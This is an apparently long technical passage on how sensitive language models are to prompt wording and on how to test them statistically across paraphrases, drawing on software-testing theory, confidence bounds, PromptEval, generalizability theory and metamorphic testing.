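The simplest way to make a model less sensitive to prompt wording is to train it on several templates for each task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* examined why this doesn't work better by calculating how training on each template would adjust every parameter. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates would have pushed 57% of the parameters in opposite directions, and averaging the adjustments reduced their overall size by about 20%. This is less conflict than chance would produce, since five templates with random directions would disagree on 94% of parameters.

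The thesis proposes a method called Prompt-TIES to deal with these conflicts:

1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the adjustments to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining adjustments and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the adjustments that have the same sign as the total.

If three templates call for adjustments of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.4, ordinary averaging gives +0.17. Prompt-TIES ignores the negative one and gives +0.45.

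The thesis reports results for four models trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others, with new tasks and templates. Each written answer's score is its word overlap with the correct answer. The thesis measures how much each question's score varied between templates, leaving out questions that the model failed with every template. The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary training on a shuffled mixture of templates.

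| Model | Score (0–100), mixture | Score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, mixture | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.2 | 50.0 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8 | 54.1 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 64.3 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.9 | 55.0 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Prompt-TIES cut the variance by 41% and 55% in the two small models, but it also lowered their average scores by 2.2 and 0.7 points. It also needs more memory, because the program must store a separate set of adjustments for every template. It helped the larger models little or not at all. The thesis used LoRA for those models and gives this as the probable reason, but the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size.

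The improvement in the small models also depends on the scoring method. Under log-likelihood scoring, variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 for Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 for Qwen, so the models' preferences among the listed answers became barely more stable. Variance can also fall because a model fails more consistently. A question that a model gets right in half the templates raises the average variance, but it no longer does so if training makes the model fail it in every template. The gap between the best and worst templates narrowed by less than 3 points in both small models.

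The reduction carried over to unfamiliar tasks and templates. However, the training and test templates came from the same collection of human-written prompts, and the thesis didn't test typing errors, so it gives no evidence that the benefit extends to kinds of rewording absent from training.

Another method penalises a model during training for giving different output probabilities under different templates. In the two Llama models, this produced the closest agreement between templates on new questions from the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. Gains from earlier methods were small even where they carried over. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes one that raised average accuracy by 2.5% on altered instructions the model had not seen in training.

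The thesis also tested whether making the hidden states of equivalent prompts more alike would make the answers more stable. The two small models were trained to give similar states to different phrasings of one question, and dissimilar states to different questions. Cosine similarity was then 0.61 higher between phrasings of the same question than between different questions in both models, compared with gaps of 0.24 and 0.06 after ordinary training on mixed templates. Yet the answers became no more stable, and both models did worse overall than with ordinary training. This counts against Liu and Chu's view that the distance between hidden states drives prompt sensitivity, although cosine similarity isn't the same measure as distance.

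## What a pass on one phrasing implies about the others

A shop tests its refund assistant, a chatbot that runs on a language model, by asking "Can I return this after 30 days?" The shop takes goods back for 30 days after purchase, and the assistant correctly says no. The tester ticks the item off, expecting that customers who ask the same thing in other words will get the same answer. That expectation rests on an inference:

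1. The assistant passed on phrasing x.
2. Phrasing y means the same as x.
3. So the assistant will pass on phrasing y.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, as happened in earlier experiments whenever a faithful paraphrase turned a right answer into a wrong one. Premise 1 is about a single event and premise 2 is about language, so neither covers how the assistant handles y. The argument also needs the premise that the assistant gets phrasings with the same meaning either all right or all wrong.

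Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give this kind of argument a general form:

M ∧ A → I

Here M is the measured score, A is a set of assumptions and I is the conclusion. The score alone never implies the conclusion, and more ambitious conclusions need more assumptions. Even their least ambitious conclusion, that a model will do about as well on new items as on the tested ones, requires that the model is independent of the test items, that the items are independent draws from one distribution, and that there are enough of them. A single question made up by the tester is too small a sample and probably doesn't come from the same distribution as customers' questions. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole benchmarks, arguing that a high score means little without reason to believe it predicts performance on related tasks.

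### Equivalence classes in ordinary software

Software testers have always had to make an assumption like this, because they can't run a program on every possible input. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes the standard approach. The tester divides the inputs into equivalence classes, whose members are "essentially the same for the purposes of testing", and tries one or more from each. The paper states the assumption explicitly, in two versions. A tester looking for bugs assumes that any member of a class would expose an error as well as any other. A tester who wants confidence in the program assumes that a correct result for one member is a reason to expect correct results for all.

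Their example is a program that sorts a list. The tester might divide lists by length into four classes: 0, 1, 2 to 100, and over 100. By grouping 2 to 100 together, the tester assumes that a list of 7 items is as good a test as a list of 70. A tester who knows that the program allocates memory in blocks of 256 would add classes for lengths below, at and above 256. The right classes therefore depend on how the program works as well as what it is for.

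A class is homogeneous if the program handles either all its members correctly or all of them incorrectly. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, called such a class a revealing subdomain, since one test reveals how the program does on the rest. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, explains why they needed the idea. A tester has a finite number of results and wants a conclusion about every input, which is impossible without some prior assumption about the inputs that nobody tried. Bougé calls this assumption a uniformity hypothesis. In Gaudel's *Testing can be formal, too* (1995), it says, slightly simplified, that for a class D:

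if the program is correct on some input in D, it is correct on every input in D.

With D as the set of all phrasings of the refund question, this is the premise missing from the tester's inference.

Gaudel points out that testers can run fewer tests if they assume more about the program. A tester who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests, while one who assumes almost nothing has to run every case. Testers should therefore always state the assumptions behind a set of tests.

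Suppose the shop used a conventional program instead of a language model. The customer enters the date of purchase, and the program makes a single comparison, accepting the return if 30 or fewer days have passed and refusing it otherwise. Day 31 and day 45 lead to the same branch of the code. A tester who has read the code has reason to think the program treats them alike, so a pass on day 31 is good evidence about day 45. Another part of the code might still extend the deadline at Christmas or miscount the days in a leap year, but the tester can look for such complications, and each one shows where to split the class. The code also shows where the class ends, so the tester knows to try day 30 as well.

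### Two wordings of the refund question

Suppose a customer writes to the chatbot, "I bought this over a month ago. Can I still send it back?" The shop's staff would give the same answer to this as to the tester's question. But the model receives a different sequence of tokens, and it has no line of code comparing a date with 30 that both questions must go through. Models can even use different internal components for two wordings of a task when they get both right, as GPT-2 Small did when two names changed places.

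In the date program, the class of late returns matches a step in the processing. The chatbot's two questions form a class because people read them as having the same meaning, and the tester needed to find out whether the model processes them alike.

The tester could instead try to define classes by the system's behaviour. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, examine this idea by grouping inputs that have the same correct output and the same actual output. For the refund question, one class holds the wordings that should get "no" and do, and another holds those that should get "no" but get "yes". Each class is homogeneous by construction. The system is correct only if the second class is empty, but a pass shows only that the first class has at least one member. To know that the second is empty, the tester would have to try every wording or find a proof.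 Hamlet and Taylor conclude that perfect classes amount to a proof of correctness, so testers can't generally have them.

Rough sameness of meaning doesn't define an equivalence class, because equivalence requires that if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z. "Can I return this after 30 days?" is close to "Can I send this back after a month?", which is close to "Can I send this back next month?" But a customer who bought the item last week may still be within the 30 days next month, so the first and last questions can have different correct answers. Requiring every version to have the same correct response prevents this drift, though someone then has to work out the correct response for each version.

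A developer can move part of the job back into ordinary code, for example by having the model only extract the purchase date from the message and pass it to the date program. Day 31 and day 45 are then equivalent for the same reason as before, and the wording affects only the extraction. *TAI3* (2025) applies equivalence classes to the parameters of an agent's tools. For each parameter, GPT-4o divides the possible values into valid, invalid and underspecified classes, with a text pattern and an example for each class. A test set for the refund tool would then include a missing date and an impossible date as well as a normal one. But two wordings that give the same date fall into the same class, so this division can't by itself show whether the model extracts the date correctly from both.

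### How much an imperfect class is worth

Using one phrasing per question is a rule for choosing tests. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) traces a standard for judging such rules to work by Goodenough and Gerhart in 1975. A rule is reliable if all the test sets it allows give the same verdict, and valid if, for every error in the program, it allows some test set that would reveal it. "Pick any one phrasing of each question" is valid, because the tester could pick any phrasing that fails. It is reliable only if the choice of phrasing never affects the result, but in earlier experiments it often did. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable rule can guarantee both properties, and began looking for practical approximations.

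Hamlet and Taylor examined how useful the approximations are by comparing partition testing, which takes inputs from every class, with random testing, which draws the same number of inputs from the whole range regardless of class. A benchmark with one phrasing per question resembles a partition test with one input per class.

The case most favourable to partition testing is one where a random input is equally likely to fall in any of K classes, one class fails on every input, and the others never fail. One test per class is certain to find the failure. K random tests, chosen without regard to class, find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴷ, which is about 63% when K is large.

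More realistic cases gave partition testing a smaller advantage. Hamlet and Taylor simulated 25 classes, each with a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input and otherwise failing on less than 5% of them. One test per class had a 75% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 66% for 25 random tests. When they varied how many classes failed badly and how homogeneous the classes were, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Partition testing did better when the classes that failed most were also the ones random inputs rarely reached. In one such simulation, it found a failure 71% of the time, compared with 48% for random testing.

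They concluded that dividing up the inputs helps mainly when it directs more tests to places where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on doubtful parts of a program, such as a routine written by the least experienced programmer. The equivalent for a language model would be to choose phrasings that have caused trouble before, such as those with typos, or harmful requests not phrased as commands.

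Failures caused by phrasing can be spread thinly across requests, which is the worst case for a test with one input per class. If every request fails in 4% of its wordings, dividing the wordings into classes by request doesn't help, because every class has the same failure rate. Twenty-five tests have a 64% chance of finding a failure with or without this division, and a single test of any particular request has a 96% chance of missing the problem.

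Later work was more favorable to partition testing. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review proofs that it is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are, if the number of tests in each class is proportional to the size of the class. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also argues that some earlier conclusions about partition testing's inefficiency were wrong. But Chen and colleagues study how to find failures, while the refund tester wants to know what follows from finding none. They also accept that the classes are very rarely all truly homogeneous.

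On that second question, Hamlet and Taylor's criticism still holds. By their calculation, passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that a program fails less than about 1 time in 25. Choosing the classes well can't make up for so few tests. They don't dispute that partition testing helps find bugs, particularly catastrophic ones that random inputs would almost never trigger.

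### The case for making the inference anyway

Someone defending the refund tester could reply that good models rarely flip between right and wrong when a question is rephrased. If a model that gets one phrasing right nearly always gets the next one right too, the missing premise is close enough to true for most purposes.

This is a good reason to expect a pass on the next phrasing, but not on every phrasing. For example, two imaginary assistants are each tested on 1,000 requests with a very large number of phrasings.

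| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests right in every phrasing | 0 | 684 |
| Requests right in 95% of phrasings | 800 | 0 |
| Requests right in half of phrasings | 0 | 152 |
| Requests never right | 200 | 164 |
| Chance of a pass on one random phrasing | 76% | 76% |
| Chance of a second pass after a first | 95% | 95% |

A tester who tries two random phrasings of each request will get the same results from both assistants, apart from chance. But if an assistant passes on one phrasing, the probability that it passes on every phrasing of that request is 90% for B (684 out of 760) and zero for A, so a low flip rate between pairs of phrasings is compatible with either probability.

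The 95% also depends on drawing both phrasings at random from the same pool. Test questions are usually tidier than customers' messages, and a pass on a tidy phrasing is weaker evidence of a pass on an untidy one. The figure comes from testing many requests in more than one phrasing, and the single pass on the refund question shows only that this request isn't one that always fails.

Another argument for generalising from one phrasing to others is based on training. The training data contains many ways of asking about returns, so there is no particular reason to expect a model to understand "return" and fail on "send back". This is inductive support, and it is strongest for common wordings. We similarly expect a sorting program that handles a list of 7 items to handle one of 70, but we can confirm that by reading the program's code, which we can't do for the model.

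Success on many past cases can also predict some things about new cases but not others. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an experiment that built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using the original method. Image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Scores on the old pictures were therefore good evidence of which classifier was better but poor evidence of how often each would be right on new pictures, and the refund tester needs to know how often the model will be right.

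The last defence is that people, too, answer reworded questions differently, yet employers trust staff after hearing them answer a question once or twice. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, have a reply based on the theory of educational testing. The usual theories treat a person's mistakes as random noise around a true level of ability. For a language model, they argue, a more realistic description is

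result = ability on the question + effect of the phrasing + noise

where the effect of the phrasing is systematic. Asking the same question again averages out the noise but leaves the effect of the phrasing in place. It would average out over many natural phrasings if the ability is defined as the model's average over them, but not over a single one.

The contrast with people is probably less sharp than this, since wording can also shift human answers systematically. But the comparison doesn't justify assuming that a model that passes on one phrasing will pass on the others. If people are also inconsistent, one answer from an employee doesn't show how that person would answer every version of the question either. An employer usually has other evidence, such as the employee's explanation of the policy, and an employee who finds a question confusing can ask what the customer means. A model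 that fails on a common wording may also mislead everyone who uses that wording, not just some customers, as one confused employee would.

### Four conclusions of increasing strength

Whether the refund tester's pass is enough depends on what the tester wants to conclude from it. Four possible conclusions, from weakest to strongest, are that the assistant:

- can answer this question correctly;
- usually does so over phrasings like these;
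- does so in nearly all phrasings;
- does so in every phrasing.

A single pass can show that the assistant is able to do this, provided the answer wasn't luck, which is a serious possibility with a yes-or-no question. An assistant that refuses every return would pass the refund test, so the tester should also ask about a return after 20 days, for which the right answer is yes. In some safety tests, the tester needs only this weakest conclusion, that the model can do something. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon in response to one phrasing is able to give them, even if it refuses other phrasings.

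A simple calculation shows how much one pass supports the stronger conclusions. Let q be the share of phrasings that the assistant gets right, and suppose the tester starts by treating every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After a pass on one random phrasing, the probability that q is greater than some value c rises from 1 − c to 1 − c².

| Conclusion | Probability before the pass | Probability after the pass |
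|---|---|---|
| Right in more than half of phrasings | 50% | 75% |
| Right in more than 95% of phrasings | 5% | 10% |
| Right in every phrasing | 0% | 0% |

One pass gives moderate support to the claim that the model usually passes on other phrasings, and very little to the claim that it passes on nearly all of them. A tester who knows from other experiments that rephrasing questions of this kind rarely changes the model's result can start with higher probabilities for these claims, and may reasonably accept the first after a single pass. Without such knowledge, the tester has to try many phrasings drawn at random to establish the second.

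The zeros in the last row come from the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that q is exactly 1. A tester could start with some weight on perfection, as someone who believed in assistant B would, and a pass would then increase that weight. But the support would come mostly from the starting belief. No finite number of passes proves the conclusion when there are always more phrasings to try. A single failure refutes it, though "usually" and "nearly all" remain open. Zhu and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never their absence".

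A conventional program can avoid this limit if its code allows a proof that covers a whole class of inputs. For an assistant that accepts free text, nobody can list all the inputs in the class. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) describes the possible inputs as open and unbounded in meaning, with typing errors, dialect, emotional language and unstated assumptions, so full coverage is impractical. The shop could instead have customers ask about late returns by pressing a button that always submits the same sentence. There would then be only one phrasing to test, although the answer may still vary between runs.

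## Statistical claims over many phrasings

A shop can't test its assistant on every way of asking about a late return, but it can estimate how often the assistant gets the answer wrong. A tester can draw phrasings at random, count the failures, and use standard statistics to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit applies only to phrasings from the same source, so the tester has to choose that source first.

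### Where the phrasings come from

A paraphrase distribution is a stated procedure for drawing phrasings at random. The tester doesn't need to know how probable each phrasing is. For the refund question, the tester could prompt a particular language model, with a fixed instruction and temperature, for one rewording of "Can I return this after 30 days?" and keep the result if a second model classifies the right answer as still "no". Changing the instruction, the temperature or the check gives a different distribution.

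Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, generated paraphrases in two ways. To look for failures, they asked a model for 100 varied paraphrases of a question in a single call. To estimate a rate, they made a separate call for each paraphrase, with the same instructions and settings. Paraphrases from a single call depend on each other because the model avoids repeating itself. This helps to find failures, but it violates the assumption of independent draws behind the rate estimate.

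The check that paraphrases preserve meaning has to cover passes as well as failures. If a tester inspects only the failures and discards those caused by faulty paraphrases, the passes that came from equally faulty paraphrases stay in the sample and make the failure rate look too low.

Software testers had to choose between these purposes long before language models existed. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which picks inputs likely to cause failures, from operational testing, which draws inputs as often as they will occur in real use. Debug testing may find more bugs, but only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability, and only if its inputs are representative. For the shop, the ideal source of inputs would be its own customers' messages.

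### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose the tester draws n phrasings independently, runs each one once and sees k failures. The Clopper-Pearson method, from 1934, finds the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with so few failures. For an upper bound with 95% confidence, it solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures when the true rate is p. With no failures, the equation shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

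p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten passes in a row give a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the failure rate, and 100 give a bound of 3%. The table shows how many tests it takes to get the bound below 5% or 1%.

| Failures | Tests for a bound under 5% | Tests for a bound under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The 95% is how often the method works. An assistant that fails on 5% of phrasings has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row. Many papers instead report a two-sided interval, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper limit after 59 passes is about 6%.

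A run of passes can therefore support a claim about nearly all phrasings, but even a 1% bound on the failure rate would allow 10,000 failures in a million requests.

Testing many questions makes lucky runs more likely. If an assistant failed on 5% of the phrasings of each of 100 questions, it would still pass 59 tests in a row on about five of them. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5% on every question, the tester can divide the 5% allowance for error by 100. The assistant then needs 149 passes in a row on each question instead of 59.

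### A worked certificate

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small programming language for this kind of test. A Lumos program describes how to generate a random prompt, send it to the model and check the response. The software repeats this a set number of times and computes the interval.

One of their examples asks Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, "Is a right turn possible?" about scenes from a driving simulator. The scenes vary at random, but the turn is always clear, so the correct answer is always yes. In heavy rain the model answered correctly on 6% of 200 scenes, which gives a 95% interval of 3% to 10% for its success rate. In clear weather the interval was 78% to 88%.

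The interval accounts for chance in the choice of scenes but not for errors in judging the answers. In one rainy scene, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. Chaudhary and colleagues count this as a failure caused by too much caution, but a driving instructor might agree with the model. A different rule for what counts as correct would give a different interval with the same stated confidence.

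The draws also have to be independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that outside tools carry nothing over between runs and behave the same way throughout. An LLM judge needs a fresh session for every response, and updating the judge partway through the test would change the distribution.

This example varied the scenes and kept the wording. A Lumos program can also call a tool that rewords prompts, but Lumos checks only that the tool returns text, not that the text keeps the prompt's meaning. Faulty rewordings matter a great deal when the tester needs a long run without failures. If 2% of them changed the right answer and the tester kept the original answer key, a perfect assistant would have about 1 chance in 400 of passing all 299 tests.

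#### Chance in the responses

With one run per phrasing, the failure rate averages over both the choice of phrasing and chance in the model's response. That is the right average for estimating how often customers who each ask once will see a failure. But it can't show whether a few phrasings always fail or many fail occasionally.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, separate the variation among a model's responses to one prompt from the variation across prompts. Their program explores the possible responses to one prompt, starting with the most probable, and adds up the probabilities of those that pass a check and those that fail it. If the passes found so far add up to 70% and the failures to 20%, the true pass rate for that prompt lies between 70% and 80%. They then draw prompts at random and calculate a confidence interval for the share of prompts on which the model is too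 likely to fail. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can use it only on open models.

Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER to test whether Qwen3-4B would reveal private email addresses under prompts designed to extract them. The lower and upper bounds on the rate of safe responses averaged 52% and 76% over ten tests. Sampling one response per prompt with the model's default decoding had given an interval of 94% to 99%. BEAVER counts everything the model could write at temperature 1, so a certificate needs to include the decoding settings as well as the paraphrase distribution.

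### Testing until the result is good enough

The Clopper-Pearson method assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. A tester who sees a failure may be tempted to start counting again, which would make the reported bound invalid. If the tester restarts after every failure, an assistant that fails on 5% of phrasings will eventually pass 59 in a row, after about 390 tests on average.

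Wang and colleagues derived a bound that stays valid however the tester decides when to stop testing. Their audit compared models before and after further training. A paraphrase passed if the training had not lowered the model's probability for the correct answer by more than a set amount, relative to its improvement on another task. A paraphrase could therefore pass even if the model answered it wrongly, but the bound applies to any test that a phrasing either passes or fails.

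The test can be treated as a series of bets. Suppose a sceptic claims that the pass rate is at most 95%. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets all of it on the model passing each phrasing in turn. A pass divides the stake by 0.95, and a failure loses everything. If the sceptic is right, these bets don't favour the tester, and by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the model passes the first 59 phrasings, the stake exceeds 20 and the tester can reject the sceptic's claim with 95% confidence.

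After t passes and no failures, the lower bound on the pass rate is 0.05^(1/t), which matches the earlier formula. Checking the results along the way does not weaken this bound as long as every phrasing passes. However, a single failure permanently sets the bound to zero, while a tester who had planned 93 tests could have one failure and still report a lower bound above 95%. Passing every time can be a demanding standard. For one of the audited models, a preliminary search through 100 paraphrases per question found at least one failure on 90 of 222 questions about stories.

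Wang and colleagues drew up to 100 test paraphrases from each of two generators, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. The lower of the two generators' bounds holds for both generators and any mixture of them, still with 95% confidence, because it can be too high only if the bound for the worse generator is too high.

The guaranteed pass rate is lower for other distributions of phrasings. If a new distribution is within total variation distance r of the audited mixture, its guaranteed pass rate is the original one minus r. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of phrasings. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no phrasing in common. With 299 passes from each generator and a distance of 0.1, the guaranteed pass rate falls from 99% to 89%.

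The audit doesn't estimate r, which may be very large for text. Two people can write in much the same style but hardly ever produce the same sentence, in which case the distance between their phrasings is close to 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. The theorem doesn't assume that similar sentences get similar results, though that may be reasonable to expect.

### Many phrasings of many questions

Ten phrasings of 100 questions give 1,000 results, but they aren't 1,000 independent tests. A model that fails a question in one phrasing is more likely to fail it in the next. The usual correction comes from survey statistics. With m phrasings per question and a correlation of ρ between two results on the same question,

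effective number of tests = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 results are equivalent to 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent tests. Extra phrasings soon add little, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of phrasings of these 100 questions would be equivalent to only 200 independent tests.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy to 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used 32 prompt configurations, which combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and either no solved examples or two. For the 13 models that did better than guessing, the correlation between results on the same question was between about 0.15 and 0.65. Testing 100 questions in ten phrasings each would be equivalent to roughly 430 independent tests at a correlation of 0.15,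 and roughly 150 at 0.65.

The correction is designed for averages and is only approximate for a run without failures. A safer method is to count each question once, as a failure if any of its ten phrasings fails. If the 100 questions were drawn at random and all of them pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 3% of such questions would fail in at least one of ten random phrasings. Treating the 1,000 results as independent would give a bound of 0.3%, which is ten times too low if results on the same question always agree.

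A tester who wants one overall failure rate should draw a new question for every phrasing. If 299 separately drawn questions each pass in one random phrasing, the 1% bound applies to the overall rate but not to the refund question, which would need 299 phrasings of its own.

### Scores over a pool of templates

Results can also be correlated because they share a template. If a tester puts every question into the same ten templates, one bad template can lower the scores on every question, and adding more questions won't average this out. The tester then needs to know how scores vary between templates, but running every question in every template takes a lot of compute.

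Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval. In its simplest form, it uses a formula from educational testing:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ measures how well a template works and β how hard a question is. A template with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of success on an easy question with β = −1, and a 27% chance on a hard one with β = 2. The method has four steps:

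1. Run a small share of the combinations, always choosing a template and a question that have had the fewest runs so far.
2. Find the values of θ and β that best fit the results.
3. Use them to predict the missing results, and average the observed and predicted results for each template.
4. Read off the median template score, the lowest 5% and so on.

Each result improves the estimates for both its question and its template, which statisticians call borrowing strength. If one template happens to be tested on harder questions than another, the formula adjusts for the difference.

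Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of MMLU scores over 100 templates, using only as many model answers as two ordinary runs of the benchmark. That is enough to test each template on only 2% of the questions, or 20 questions from a test of 1,000. If the tester scored each template only on its own 20 questions, the scores would vary widely by chance. Even if every template had a true accuracy of 70%, the top and bottom 5% of scores would be more than 30 points apart.

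Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5th percentile of scores across a pool of prompt templates for products whose users know little about prompting, and the 95th percentile for what an expert could achieve. Both figures are only as representative as the pool.

The formula also assumes that a template that is better for one question is better for all of them. Earlier experiments contradict this, since the worst phrasing of one request had no particular relation to the worst phrasing of another. PromptEval can still estimate a template's average score well, because errors on individual questions partly cancel out. It is less suited to predicting whether a model will correctly answer one customer's question when it is reworded.

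### How many phrasings to use

Generalizability theory, which also comes from educational testing, helps to choose the number of phrasings. It divides the variation in results among its sources, much as Brittlebench's formula separates questions from phrasings. Li and Ni used it to calculate how reliably a test shows which questions are hard for a model. With one configuration, the reliability is

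g(1) = question variance / (question variance + error variance)

Averaging over K configurations divides the error variance by K, so

g(K) = K g(1) / (1 + (K − 1) g(1))

On ARC-Easy, g(1) was at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging over all 32 configurations gave at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing, and about 0.55 for the two that didn't.

These figures describe the difficulty of questions, and a model's overall score can be much steadier. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy varied by only 1.1 points across the 32 configurations, yet its g(1) was 0.65. It got about 96% of the questions right, and the prompt partly determined which ones it missed.

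Solving the second formula for K gives the number of configurations needed for a chosen reliability.

| Model | g(1) | Configurations for 0.8 | Configurations for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.36 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.15 | 23 | 51 |

The tester has to estimate g(1) from a pilot test, and a small pilot may be almost useless. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applied the same theory to five versions of a question asking Gemini to recommend brands, to find how many repeated runs would reliably show which versions produced more brand names. The estimate was 56 runs, but the uncertainty range started at 19 and had no finite upper limit.

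The right reliability coefficient depends on the purpose of the test. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes relative from absolute reliability. A template that lowers every result equally doesn't change the order of the items, so it counts as error only for absolute reliability. Relative reliability is enough for finding the hardest questions, but showing that a model is at least 90% accurate requires absolute reliability.

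Sclar and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 4 points between formats on their median task. With that spread, a tester would need about 16 random formats to estimate the average score over formats to within 2 points with 95% confidence, provided each format is tested on enough questions to make other errors small.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more phrasings. If a tester runs P phrasings of one question R times each, the variance of the average is

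phrasing variance / P + run variance / (P × R)

If the total number of calls, P × R, is fixed, the variance is lowest with many phrasings and one run of each. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests repeating runs until the 95% interval for the mean is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 points on a five-point scale. With a single prompt, this rule reduces only the second term of the variance.

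Some repeated runs are still necessary to separate chance from phrasing. Chance accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance on the creative tasks in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026).

Some differences between prompts shouldn't be averaged over. Li and Ni average over wordings and option orders, which published results rarely mention. They compare models separately with and without solved examples, because results usually state the number of examples. Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no examples and 16.6 points ahead with two. The average puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead, which describes neither case. Their confidence intervals apply only to the prompts they used, although the rankings mostly carried over to others. Of 93 pairs of models with a clear and consistent winner on ARC-Easy, one pair's ranking reversed under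 four new wordings.

### Beyond the sampled phrasings

Customers may write in ways that the paraphrase generator never does. If one message in 50 is like this and the assistant fails on all of them, its failure rate with customers will be at least 2%, even if it passed thousands of generated paraphrases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be too optimistic for distributions they did not sample.

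The bound also offers little protection against someone who keeps rewording a request to make the assistant fail. At a failure rate of 1%, even random rewordings have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure in 299 tries.

A model can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time on one wording. If that wording makes up 0.5% of the generator's output, the overall failure rate can be well within a 1% bound, and 299 random tests have a 22% chance of missing the wording. Testing more phrasings tends to reveal more variation. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the number of different answers to a question kept rising as the testers added paraphrases, up to the maximum of five.

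Faghih and colleagues therefore suggest reporting, alongside the average, the share of questions that a model gets right in every paraphrase and the share it gets right in at least one. Like the worst-phrasing score, both shares depend on the number of paraphrases. If a model gets each question right in 95% of phrasings, the share it gets right in every phrasing would be about 60% with ten phrasings and 8% with fifty.

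The bound also applies to only one version of the system. Frankl and colleagues point out that fixing a bug can cause new failures, though people usually assume it doesn't. If the shop rewrites its assistant's instructions after a failure, or the provider replaces the model, the earlier passes came from a different system. They may still be a reason for optimism if the change was small, but the 95% confidence no longer applies. To get a new bound, the tester needs to draw new phrasings, because the developer may have adjusted the instructions until the old ones passed.

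## Metamorphic testing: checking relations between outputs

To count failures, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether an output is correct. For the refund question, the shop's written policy can be the oracle. For thousands of real customer messages, someone would have to work out each correct answer by hand. Metamorphic testing avoids much of this work by comparing a system's answers with each other. The tester may not know the right answer to a message, but often knows that a reworded version should get the same answer.

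### Testing programs without an oracle

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced the method for conventional software. Testers usually set aside a test that reveals no error, but Chen and colleagues used its result to design further tests. In one example, a program looks for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It checks the middle entry and then searches whichever half must contain the number. Because of a programming error, it skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. A search for 25 still gives the right position, 6. It follows that 18 and 40, the neighbours of 25, are in positions 5 and 7. Searching for them exposes the error, because the program finds neither. (The numbers in the list are therefore not a homogeneous class.)

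Another of their examples, finding the shortest route through a large network, has no practical oracle because it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. And if the shortest route passes through v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total. If a program's outputs break either rule, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the true distance.

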